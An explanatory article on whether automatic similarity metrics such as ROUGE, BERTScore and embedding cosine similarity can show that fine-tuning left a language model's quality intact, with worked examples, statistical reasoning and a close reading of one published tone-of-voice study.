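# Can automatic similarity metrics certify that fine-tuning left a model's quality intact?

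## What would it mean to certify that fine-tuning left a model's quality intact?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to give a general-purpose model a tone of voice, a house format or expertise in a particular field. Narrow fine-tuning means training on one task, style or domain without intending to change anything else. The base model is the model just before fine-tuning, even if it had already learned to follow instructions. A regression is any property that is worse after fine-tuning than before.

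Developers often look for regressions with similarity metrics, which are formulas or models that score how closely an output resembles a reference. The reference is a text, usually written in advance, that counts as the expected answer. ROUGE counts shared words and phrases. Other metrics compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or texts, with similar lists for those used in similar ways. BERTScore compares embeddings word by word, while cosine similarity is usually applied to whole answers. If the average score doesn't fall, the developer reports that fine-tuning did no harm. Whether the score supports that claim depends on what "no harm" means, and people use the phrase in several senses.

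### Why a change of style can have side effects

A language model works largely by multiplying its input by big grids of numbers, the weight matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper alternative that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. It leaves each original matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the model then runs on

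W′ = W + BA

The rank, the number of columns in B and rows in A, determines how many numbers there are to train. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, while W holds nearly 17 million. B starts as all zeros, so the fine-tuned model begins as an exact copy of the base model and drifts away from it during training. Even with far fewer numbers to train, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets in the experiments behind Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*.

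Although fine-tuning trains few numbers, BA is as large as W, and the model applies it to every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the training examples. A developer who trains a model on friendly answers about opening hours also changes how it computes answers about medicines. The training rewards only a match with the new examples, so it doesn't penalize the loss of abilities those examples don't use. A common remedy is to mix in some of the original training data, but *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out that few developers can do this, because the makers of most modern models withhold all or part of that data.

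Researchers call the resulting damage catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gets better at the new task and worse at things it could do before. Despite the name, it is not clear how much forgetting to expect. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, now an old model, on programming and on mathematics, then tested it on common-sense and school science questions. After training on programming instructions, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 on average and a LoRA version scored 0.509. After the longest training on mathematics problems, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for a high-rank LoRA. LoRA reduced forgetting but did not prevent it, and longer training tended to increase it.

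Newer and broader evidence shows less forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after further training in almost 30 cases and found low to moderate forgetting in most of them. Training an instruction-following model on a small set of worked reasoning examples did hardly any damage. However, models trained on a large but narrow set of code data forgot a good deal in every category of question. Part of that loss was probably a failure to follow instructions. When the options were numbers and the question asked for an option's letter, a model would answer with the number.

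Companies run into this too. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that when Thomson Reuters, the legal and news publisher, first tried fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, the models improved on the target tasks but other capabilities deteriorated. Damage is thus common enough to worry about but far from certain. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that predicted it in the larger training runs, so a developer has to measure the model at hand.

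### The usual check

To check whether fine-tuning preserved quality, developers usually set aside some pairs of questions and reference answers before training. After training, both the base model and the fine-tuned model answer those questions, and a similarity metric scores each answer against its reference. If the fine-tuned model's average score is no lower than the base model's, the developer reports that quality held. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, followed this procedure with cosine similarity after teaching several models to sound conversational.

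People like this method because, once the references exist, nobody has to read or label anything, and the same answers get the same score every time. The documentation of AgentScope, a software toolkit, advertises "fast execution, zero cost, and deterministic results" for graders of this type. People also use these metrics out of habit. According to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a history of how researchers judge machine-written text, by 2010 researchers expected a translation paper to report BLEU (an older word-overlap score) and a summarization paper to report ROUGE. Specialists in text generation still insisted on human judges, and could already cite work suggesting that the metrics were unreliable for their purposes. The habit has lasted in summarization, where *References Matter* (2025) found ROUGE in 79% of recent papers at the field's main conferences and BERTScore in 44%.

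Commercial tools have made the check even easier. With Microsoft's *Textual similarity evaluators*, a developer supplies the model's response and an expected response, which Microsoft calls the "ground truth", and gets back an overlap score and a pass or fail verdict, with a default pass mark of 0.5. Microsoft recommends the overlap scores for cases where exact overlap is the criterion, such as machine translation. OpenAI's *Graders* described a similar tool for comparing paragraph-length answers with those of experts. OpenAI has scheduled its evaluation graders for shutdown on November 30, 2026, and will accept no new self-serve fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Fine-tuning continues elsewhere, much of it on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

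The labels on such tools can overstate what the scores measure. AWS's tutorial *Evaluate an Amazon Bedrock model for text summarization accuracy* has a model summarize texts and then measures the "accuracy" of the summaries with ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERTScore. All three measure resemblance to a reference, so a summary can score well and still get a date wrong.

Some practitioners reject similarity metrics for most evaluation. Hamel Husain's FAQ entry *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025) calls them "not useful for evaluating LLM outputs in most AI applications". Its example is an assistant for estate agents that suggests viewings of homes that are not available. A similarity score won't catch that error, but a few lines of code that check the calendar will. The FAQ does accept such scores for search and for measuring how varied a model's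 outputs are. This advice rests on experience and an example rather than an experiment, so it settles little by itself, but it does raise the right question of what exactly the developer is afraid of losing.

### What "quality" covers

Quality consists of several properties, and a model can lose one while keeping the rest. Suppose a pharmacy fine-tunes its telephone assistant to sound friendlier.

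| Property | Meaning | An example of its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | What the output says is true of the world. | The assistant tells a caller that ibuprofen is an antibiotic. |
| Faithfulness | The source text in the prompt supports everything in the output. | The leaflet in the prompt says "every eight hours"; the assistant says every six. |
| Calibration | The model's confidence agrees with how often it is right. | The assistant sounds certain about drug interactions and gets a third of them wrong. |
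| Safety | The model refuses harmful requests and gives no harmful or deceptive answers unprompted. | The assistant explains to a caller how to forge a prescription. |
| Fluency and relevance | The output reads naturally and answers the question. | A caller asks about a refund and hears the opening hours. |

People most often confuse the first two. Suppose the prompt contains an old notice saying that the pharmacy closes at six, but it now closes at eight. An assistant that answers "six" is faithful to the notice but wrong. If it instead answers "eight" because of something it learned in training, it is correct but unfaithful to the notice. The pharmacy will prefer the first kind of answer if it trusts its notices more than the model's memory. "Hallucination" can mean either content that the source doesn't support or content that is false, so the word needs a qualifier whenever the difference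 matters. Microsoft uses "groundedness" to mean faithfulness to the supplied context.

Unlike the others, calibration can't be judged from a single answer. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be right, and checking this requires all hundred. Safety shows mainly in a model's responses to requests that a test set of ordinary customer questions is unlikely to contain.

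### Three claims and one certificate

Even for a single property, three different claims pass for a clean bill of health.

"The score did not fall" is the weakest. It describes one run of one metric on one set of questions, and anybody can confirm it by looking at two averages. Those averages can hide a lot, even when the score is plain accuracy and no similarity metric is involved. Harmon and colleagues count the questions that a model got right before training and wrong after it (forgetting, F) and those that went the other way (backward transfer, BT), each as a share of all questions. The change in average accuracy is then

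change in accuracy = BT − F

If the pharmacy's assistant loses 80 correct answers out of 1,000 and gains 80 others, its average stays the same, but callers who ask the first 80 questions now get wrong answers. Harmon and colleagues note that knowing one American president does not compensate for forgetting another. Their raw counts need correcting for lucky guesses, though. Two models that guess at random on two-option questions will show 25% forgetting even though neither knew any of the answers. A developer therefore has to decide whether the promise covers the net change or the number of correct answers lost.

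A finding of "no significant difference" means that chance alone could plausibly have produced a gap as large as the observed one. Suppose the base model answers 45 of 50 questions correctly, and the fine-tuned model gets five of those wrong but two others right, for a total of 42. Accuracy has dropped from 90% to 84%, but a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.45, which is far from significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for the true change runs from a loss of 16 percentage points to a gain of 4, so the developer could honestly report no significant difference for a model that has become much worse. The smaller the test, the easier this claim is to make, and a test with three questions practically guarantees it.

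The third claim is "the model is not worse by more than a stated amount". The developer names a property and fixes in advance the largest loss it would tolerate, say two percentage points. The data then have to rule out any larger loss. Statisticians call this procedure a non-inferiority test. The 50 questions above fail it, because their results are still consistent with a loss of 16 points. Having too little data makes this claim harder to establish, whereas it made the second claim easier. Only the third claim is a certificate, because only it limits how large the loss could be.

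To certify that quality is intact, a metric must respond to the loss in question, so its score must fall if, for example, wrong dosages become more common. The sample must also be large enough to distinguish a loss of the size that matters from chance. Developers can meet the second requirement by adding questions, but that does not help with the first. If a metric does not respond to wrong dosages, testing it on ten thousand answers will give a very precise estimate of something other than dosage errors.

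Meeting the first condition can be expensive. Lorica lists what Thomson Reuters had to draw on, including more than 3,000 legal and tax experts and evaluations that could detect a model improving in law while getting worse elsewhere. Most developers have nothing comparable, which largely explains why a free score appeals to them. But it is easy to test whether a given metric meets the condition, by planting errors of a known kind in good answers and seeing whether the score drops.

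## How do similarity metrics score a text, and which errors barely move the score?

If you know how a metric computes its score, you can predict fairly well which planted errors will lower it. The examples below compare an invented reference, "The pool closed in 1967, a year after its owner died", with a few answers a model might give instead.

### ROUGE and shared words

ROUGE dates from 2004, when researchers judged summaries mainly by reading them. Lin, in *ROUGE*, put the cost of even a simple manual evaluation on a large scale at more than 3,000 hours of work. ROUGE instead counts the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that a machine's summary shares with a human one. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words. If one text repeats an n-gram, the extra copies count only if the other text repeats it too. Two fractions follow:

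recall R = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference

precision P = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the output

Lin defined ROUGE-N as recall alone. Researchers now commonly report F1, which is high only when both fractions are high:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

ROUGE-L doesn't use a fixed n. It finds the longest sequence of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of each text to get recall and precision. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-2 gives "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score, because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 but still gives the second 0.5, although it reverses killer and victim. BLEU, the older translation metric, is based on precision. It averages the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the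 reference, usually for n from 1 to 4, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short.

The pool sentence has eleven words. An answer that says 1976 but is otherwise identical shares ten of them, so precision, recall and F1 are all 10/11, or 0.91. The wrong year changes two of the ten word pairs, so ROUGE-2 is 0.80. A correct paraphrase, "It shut in 1967, twelve months following the death of the proprietor", has twelve words and shares only "in", "1967" and one "the". Its precision is 3/12, its recall 3/11 and its F1 6/23, or 0.26.

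| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pool closed in 1976, a year after its owner died. | No | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| The pool never closed in 1967, a year after its owner died. | No | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| The owner died in 1967, a year after its pool closed. | No | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| It shut in 1967, twelve months following the death of the proprietor. | Yes | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

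All three wrong answers score higher than the right one on every version of ROUGE. The answer that reverses the order of events gets a perfect ROUGE-1 because it uses the same eleven words as the reference. ROUGE gives every word equal weight, so the year matters no more than "a". In an answer ten times as long, the same error would lower the score by about 0.01 instead of 0.09.

Suppose fine-tuning adds a wrong year to one answer in twenty. If each wrong year lowers an answer's ROUGE-1 score by 0.09, the average falls by less than 0.005. Suppose the model also picks up the phrasing of the references, as fine-tuning on similar texts encourages it to do. Each time it replaces a correct paraphrase with the exact wording of the reference, that answer's score rises by 0.74, enough to offset eight wrong years. The average can therefore rise while the model becomes less accurate. It can also fall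 without any loss of quality if the model's new tone moves its wording away from the references.

### BERTScore and similar words

Metrics that count matching words were known to give good paraphrases low scores. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". The paper's metric still matches word by word but also gives credit for near matches.

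BERTScore first runs each text through a pretrained language model such as BERT, which turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding that depends on the surrounding words. It then compares every token in the reference with every token in the output by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Each token gets paired with its most similar counterpart in the other text. Zhang and colleagues call this matching greedy, because each token takes its best partner even if another token has already taken it. If x₁ … xₘ are the embeddings of the reference tokens and y₁ … yₙ those of the output, all scaled to length 1, then

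R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

and F1 combines the two as before. Recall is thus the average of the best matches for the reference's tokens, and precision the average of the best matches for the output's.

Embeddings score the paraphrase about the pool much more fairly. "Shut" pairs with "closed" and "proprietor" with "owner", and each pair adds most of a point where ROUGE added nothing. But the wrong year also gets credit, because writers use 1967 and 1976 in almost identical ways, so the two years have similar embeddings. If their similarity were 0.9 and every other word matched perfectly, recall would be 10.9/11, or 0.99, whereas ROUGE counted the year as a complete miss. Embeddings therefore fix most of the undeserved low scores for paraphrases, but they do little to lower the undeserved high scores for wrong answers and may even raise them.

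Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations from most to least similar to the reference, once by human ratings and once by BERTScore. One translation blamed unemployment on poor English where the reference said German. Human judges ranked it 558th, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another said Hungary closed its border on Tuesday night instead of Monday night, and ranked 413th with the judges and 135th with BERTScore. A third gave a man's height as 1.80 metres where the reference had 5ft 11in. The judges ranked it 124th, but BERTScore ranked it 551st. The examples show that BERTScore can miss such errors, but not how often it does, because Zhang and colleagues chose them for the large gaps between the two rankings.

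A larger test in the same work used sentences with swapped words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". It measured how often a true paraphrase outscored a false one, where guessing would give 50%. On ordinary pairs of questions, the rate was 76% for BERTScore and 74% for ROUGE-L. On the swapped sentences, it fell to 69% for BERTScore and 54% for ROUGE-L. This suggests that contextual embeddings carry some information about word order, though BERTScore still ranked nearly a third of those comparisons wrongly.

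BERTScore has an optional setting that gives rare words more weight. This should help catch wrong years and names, but a wrong one still scores well if BERTScore rates it as similar to the correct one. In the translation tests, the setting sometimes helped slightly and sometimes not at all.

Raw BERTScores are also easy to misread, because they occupy a narrow band near the top of the scale. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues scored a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences, took the average b as a baseline, and rescaled:

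rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

In one German-to-English test, rescaling lowered a raw F1 of 0.943 to 0.664, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. Two unrelated English sentences can therefore be expected to score around 0.83 before rescaling, so a pass mark of 0.5 on raw scores would let through practically anything. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change any ranking, so it can't help a metric separate right answers from wrong ones.

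### One embedding for the whole answer

Many developers use a still simpler method. An embedding model turns the entire reference into one list of numbers, u, and the entire answer into another, v. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A single list now has to represent the topic, tone, facts and logic of a whole text, and topic tends to dominate. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces part of the problem to the field's common definition of similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. That definition is wrong for checking answers, though it suits search engines, where somebody looking up whether a drug causes headaches wants to find the page that says it doesn't.

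Negating a sentence can move its similarity score less than a harmless change of emphasis does. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" for a grants programme. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. Most published measurements of negation cover only a few sentences.

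Similarity metrics can also miss errors in short texts. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compares three embedding models on medical phrases. They scored the similarity of "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" at 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. The model that gave 0.96 also scored "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" at 0.97, but gave only 0.92 to "Stage II cancer" and "Stage 2 cancer", which mean the same thing. Another of the three gave the diabetes pair only 0.56, so a developer can't assume that a result from one embedding model holds for another.

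Researchers have studied errors in numbers more systematically. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that they generally struggled to represent numerical details accurately, such as the difference between 2% and 20% growth. *FinNuE* (2025) reports a milder weakness for BERTScore in its easiest test. Given two altered versions of a financial statement, BERTScore ranked the one with the number closer to the original higher 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so changed numbers do affect the score. When *FinNuE* used several versions with graded differences, BERTScore no longer kept them in the right order, and in finance a change of 0.1 percentage points can matter.

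*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists the edits that a stricter embedding would have to separate from true paraphrases: negations, swapped subjects and objects, and adjectives attached to the wrong noun. As its title indicates, training embeddings to be sensitive to these edits makes them generalize less well in search, so the makers of general-purpose embedding models have a reason not to do it.

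### Metrics that learn from human ratings

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) classes BLEURT and COMET as model-based metrics, separate from word overlap and BERTScore. Each is a pretrained language model trained further to predict human ratings of machine translations. COMET normally uses the original text as well as the reference. Neither metric uses a fixed rule for adding up word similarities, so if the raters penalized wrong names heavily and synonyms hardly at all, the metric can learn to do the same.

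Relying on human ratings is also a weakness of learned metrics. Zhang and colleagues objected that earlier learned metrics need costly human judgments and may generalize poorly to new domains. A metric trained on ratings of translated news has not been trained to recognize what makes a pharmacy's answer dangerous. Its score may still be useful there, but the developer would have to test that.

### What planted errors do to the scores

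He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the most systematic early stress test in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. They used source texts that each had several human-written versions, such as 1,000 German sentences with two English translations each, or 100 news articles with eleven summaries each. One human version stood in for the machine's output, and the rest served as references. They then damaged the stand-in in controlled ways, increasing the damage step by step. Ten kinds of damage affected fluency, such as missing articles or repeated words, and eight affected content, such as negated sentences, switched names and sentences replaced by irrelevant ones. A metric passed if its average score fell steadily as the damage increased.

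Most metrics passed most of these tests, including the negations and switched names. BLEU passed every one of its translation tests. The main surprise was that ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and the F1 version of BERTScore did not fall as they should have when He and colleagues cut off the ends of news summaries. Two people who summarize the same article tend to agree more at the beginning than at the end, so cutting the end raised BERTScore's precision, which cancelled the loss of recall. BERTScore did detect truncation in the single-sentence translations, where the two human versions were nearly identical.

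He and colleagues also used a program to search for small edits that BERTScore would not penalize. It found some, such as changing "seven coworkers" to "eight", which raised the score by 0.28%. But when they turned the patterns into general rules and applied them to the whole dataset, BERTScore penalized the edits overall. Changed numbers escaped a penalty only in some sentences.

These results make the metrics look much better than the pool example does, because He et al. tested only whether the score fell when they deliberately damaged the text and changed nothing else. Under those conditions, even a tiny fall is detectable. After fine-tuning, the wording of every answer may change, so the effect of a few more errors on the score has to be distinguished from the effect of the new wording.

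The size of the fall therefore matters, and *REBEAL* (2026), a study of translation metrics, measures it. It puts the errors in the reference instead of the translation, which should make little difference to BERTScore because F1 treats the two texts alike. A reference in the wrong language lowered BERTScore by 0.060 on average, and one that didn't correspond to the source sentence lowered it by 0.066. Reversing the meaning of the reference lowered it by only 0.011, and swapping names in the reference raised it by 0.037. A metric that was insensitive to the swap would give about the same score as before, so part of that rise may come from how the swapped references were made.

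*REBEAL* finds learned metrics more robust. On its measure of failure, where higher is worse, BERTScore got 0.95 for swapped names, while the two best reference-based metrics got 0.27 and 0.23. But learned metrics have their own weaknesses. When He and colleagues submitted entire news articles as summaries of themselves, COMET scored them almost the same as summaries written by people (−0.584 against −0.575). A version of COMET that uses no reference scored untranslated German sentences higher than good English translations of them.

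### Contradicted conclusions in MedMeta

Planted errors are artificial, and the errors models make themselves may affect the scores differently. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) comes closer to real use because the models write the false text themselves. Seven models wrote conclusions for 81 medical meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier studies, and the published conclusions served as references. The models worked under several conditions. In one, they received the abstracts of the underlying studies, and in another, they received the same abstracts after a language model had reversed the findings.

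The models turned the reversed evidence into coherent conclusions that contradicted the published ones, and none of them rejected it. A panel of three other language models scored the conclusions from 0 to 5. The tested models' averages ranged from 2.55 to 3.16 with the true abstracts and from 0.98 to 1.19 with the reversed ones.

BERTScore hardly changed across the three conditions that Ha and colleagues compared, with every model's average between 0.830 and 0.855. Gemini Flash 2.5 dropped from 0.855 with true evidence to 0.845 with reversed evidence. One model stayed at 0.840, and the other five scored slightly higher with reversed evidence than with true evidence. With standard errors of 0.010 to 0.013, none of these differences is meaningful. A developer relying on BERTScore would not have noticed that the models had gone from roughly right to wrong.

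Ha and colleagues checked their LLM judges against people with medical backgrounds, but only on conclusions that models wrote from the true abstracts or from memory. The exact size of the drop under reversed evidence therefore depends on the judges alone, although its direction follows from the design. Ha and colleagues also don't say which language model supplied the embeddings for BERTScore. If they used the one that Zhang and colleagues recommend for English, without rescaling, then all of the scores are just above the baseline for random pairs of sentences. That would help explain why the averages looked so alike. Rescaling still wouldn't make the metric better at telling them apart, because it would multiply the differences and the standard errors by the same factor.

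### Swapped answers and real mistakes

A metric can also look good because the planted errors are too easy to detect. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested detectors that compare an answer with the source documents the model was given and flag it as a hallucination (an unfaithful answer) if the two are too far apart. The main detector averages three scores: the cosine distance between the answer and the closest document, an entailment model's estimate of whether the documents support each sentence, and the share of words in the answer that have no close match in the documents.

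Each detector needs a threshold above which it flags an answer. Sinha set it with conformal prediction, which uses known examples to guarantee a chosen success rate on similar new ones. The target was to catch about 95% of unfaithful answers, which left open how many sound answers the detector would flag by mistake.

| Test set | Source of the errors | Unfaithful answers caught | Sound answers falsely flagged |
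|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2 | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The detector perfectly separated sound answers from answers swapped in from other questions, with no overlap in scores. A swapped answer is usually about a different topic, and embeddings are good at telling topics apart. On HaluEval, unfaithful answers averaged 0.332 and sound ones 0.302, with a spread of more than 0.1 in each group. Cosine distance alone also flagged every sound answer on HaluEval, as did a larger embedding model from OpenAI.

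The 100% figure depends partly on the requirement to catch 95% of the errors. A few unfaithful answers were very close to their sources, and to catch them Sinha's method had to set the threshold so low that it also flagged every sound answer. When the target was relaxed to 80%, it still flagged 90% of sound answers. The samples are also small. The RAGTruth figure is based on 65 sound answers. WikiBio has 238 texts, 92% of which contain errors, so its 50% figure is based on fewer than twenty error-free texts. This is one author's study of models that are now old, and other researchers would need to repeat it before anyone relied on the exact percentages.

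The entailment score also performed poorly in the study, though it should be better suited to the task than embeddings. Used alone, it flagged every sound answer on HaluEval, and a stronger combination of entailment models still flagged 57%. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model acting as judge, did clearly better. It flagged only 7% of sound answers, but it caught just 67% of the unfaithful ones. Sinha estimates that at the same catch rate, the embedding detector would still flag about 78% of sound answers.

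Sinha's detectors compare answers with source documents, while the usual check after fine-tuning compares them with references, so the percentages don't carry over directly. The underlying difficulty probably does, because an answer with the wrong year is about as close to a leaflet containing the right year as to a reference containing it. The contrast between swapped answers and models' own mistakes also matters to developers who want to test a metric by planting errors, since nearly any metric will pass if they plant only crude ones.

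### What similarity scores do detect

Crude failures do happen after fine-tuning, and similarity scores are a cheap way to find them.

- Wrong topic. Besides Sinha's swapped answers, He and colleagues tried a piece of boilerplate that merely declared itself a coherent and relevant summary. UniEval, an evaluator built on a language model, rated it above the human summaries. ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 to 0.126.
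- Wrong language. An answer in German shares few words with an English reference, and *REBEAL* shows BERTScore falling as well, by over five times as much as for a reversed meaning.
- Repetition. If a model gives the right answer about the pool and then repeats "a year after its owner died" three more times, ROUGE-1 F1 drops from 1.00 to 0.55. Recall alone would stay at 1.00, so the choice of variant matters. ROUGE and BERTScore both passed the repetition test of He and colleagues, which several metrics based on a language model's probabilities failed.
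- Truncation, as long as good answers closely resemble the reference. Stopping after "The pool closed in 1967" gives a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.63. For longer texts with many good phrasings, a developer should look at recall separately.
- Copying the source. When He and colleagues handed in whole articles as summaries, BERTScore's F1 fell from 0.223 to 0.065, although its recall rose.
- Collapse, where the model gives much the same output whatever the prompt. The score then falls towards the baseline for unrelated texts, which may be well above zero. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of systems that try to read language from brain recordings, found that fixed outputs which ignored the recordings still got respectable BERTScores. Nearly every word in them was wrong.

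To check for collapse, a developer can compare the fine-tuned model's score with the base model's score and with the score of answers shuffled between questions. If the fine-tuned model scores no better than the shuffled answers, something has gone badly wrong, even if its score is high.

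## What did one published similarity check of a fine-tuned model show?

The tone-of-voice study by Marquardt and Brule is a useful case because they published the results of every training run. They worked with Restack, a company that sells software for running custom models. They mainly wanted to know whether fine-tuning or prompting is the better way to give a voice assistant a natural, conversational tone, and fine-tuning did much better. They also checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the answers, and they write in the abstract that an analysis of semantic similarity "confirmed that fine-tuning did not degrade content quality".

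### The questions and the expected answers

Marquardt and Brule took passages from the English Wikipedia and had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, write a question about each passage and answer it. Gemini then rewrote the answer in a conversational tone, with instructions to keep the content the same. A rewritten answer entered the dataset only if it scored at least 75 on the Flesch reading-ease test, where higher scores mean easier text:

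score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

If an answer failed, Gemini simplified it again, and the pair was discarded after a third failure. This produced 10,000 question-answer pairs, 1,000 of which were reserved for testing.

One training example is a question about why Claiborne H. Kinnard Jr.'s swimming pool closed and what remains at the site. In Gemini's first answer, his widow "made the decision to close the pool". In the rewritten version, which begins with "Well" and scores 83, she "decided to shut it down".

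The Flesch formula doesn't measure truth, so an answer with the wrong year can score as well as one with the right year. It also gives long words a lower score, and technical terms are often long. A model can raise its reading-ease score by leaving out precise terms, which is one way training for this style could remove content.

### The scores

Each model answered the 1,000 held-out questions. Marquardt and Brule counted an answer as conversational if its Flesch score was at least 60. They checked content by measuring the cosine similarity between each answer and its reference, using embeddings from Alibaba's *gte-modernbert-base*. Each cell below shows the share of conversational answers and then the average similarity.

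| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 100 examples | After 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.0%, 0.79 | 77.5%, 0.84 | 97.4%, 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8%, 0.81 | 73.4%, 0.85 | 98.1%, 0.87 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 29.4%, 0.85 | 90.8%, 0.86 | 97.8%, 0.87 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 45.6%, 0.86 | 90.1%, 0.86 | 97.6%, 0.88 |

The two Llama rows use the settings of the 1B model that Restack released. With other settings, four runs of the 1B model reached 0.86. Marquardt and Brule write that similarity increased under all fine-tuning conditions. To two decimal places, similarity was unchanged in six of the 92 fine-tuned runs and fell in none.

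It is hard to say whether 0.85 is a good score because, as with BERTScore, unrelated texts can score well above zero, and the baseline varies between embedding models. In the examples that Alibaba publishes for the embedding model, the question "what is the capital of China?" scores 0.71 with "Beijing" and 0.43 with a question about sorting algorithms in Python. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026), a study of systems that reuse stored answers to similar questions, found that random pairs of questions averaged 0.69 to 0.76 under gte-base, another model of the same family, and about 0 under MiniLM. Marquardt and Brule don't report a score for answers shuffled between questions, so readers can't tell how close to 0.85 irrelevant answers would have scored.

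### If the score measured content quality

Marquardt and Brule assume that larger models score higher because they are better at giving correct answers. By that reasoning, the fine-tuned 1B model would give better content than an untuned model with eight times as many parameters (0.85 against 0.81). It would also match the untuned gpt-4o-mini and, in its four best runs, the untuned gpt-4.1-mini. They don't draw that conclusion, and it would be a strange one, because the training data cover random Wikipedia topics and so offer little help with the particular facts in the held-out questions.

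The runs with very little training make this reading even less plausible. In one of them, training on 100 examples raised the 1B model's score from 0.79 to 0.85, as high as the released version scored after 9,000. A hundred answers about other subjects can't teach a model the facts behind a thousand new questions, so most of the rise must have another cause.

The reference answers are the obvious possible explanation. Gemini wrote them in the same way as the training answers, with the same rewriting and reading-ease filter. The test therefore compares the fine-tuned model's output with the style it was trained on, while the untuned model has to match that style from a prompt. Any effect of style on the embeddings will favour the fine-tuned model, whether or not its answers are factually correct.

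### How much of the rise is style?

Marquardt and Brule published enough figures to compare style and similarity run by run, though they don't make that comparison themselves. They fine-tuned the 1B model 72 times with different settings and amounts of data. The table below groups those runs by the share of their answers that were conversational. Before fine-tuning, that share was between 22% and 33% and the similarity was 0.79.

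| Conversational answers | Number of runs | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40% | 6 | 0.79–0.80 |
| 40–50% | 16 | 0.80–0.82 |
| 50–90% | 12 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Over 90% | 38 | 0.84–0.86 |

The correlation between the raw style and similarity scores is about 0.97, and knowing how conversational a run's answers were lets you predict its similarity score to within about 0.01. The similarity score therefore added almost no information to the style score it was supposed to complement. This doesn't prove that style caused the rise in similarity, since more training and higher learning rates change many things about a model at once.

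Other research shows that changes in style can affect similarity scores more than errors in content do. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, created 500 rewritten sentences to test this. For each original sentence, one rewrite kept the content but changed the style a lot, and another stayed closer to the original wording but contained an error. In one original, the president of China has lunch with the Brazilian president. In the faithful rewrite, the two "strengthen important ties over lunch", while in the faulty one the Chinese president enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady.

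Three people rated how well each rewrite preserved the content of the original sentence. Cosine similarity between the rewrite and the original had a correlation of 0.01 with their ratings. A large Llama 3 model that also compared the rewrite with the original, and was told which change of style to expect, reached 0.82. For the 100 rewrites that also had a reference in the new style, measuring cosine similarity to the reference instead didn't help, as the correlations were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, Pauli and colleagues designed the test to be hard. On the ordinary output of style-transfer systems, cosine similarity to the original correlated with human ratings at between 0.51 and 0.69.

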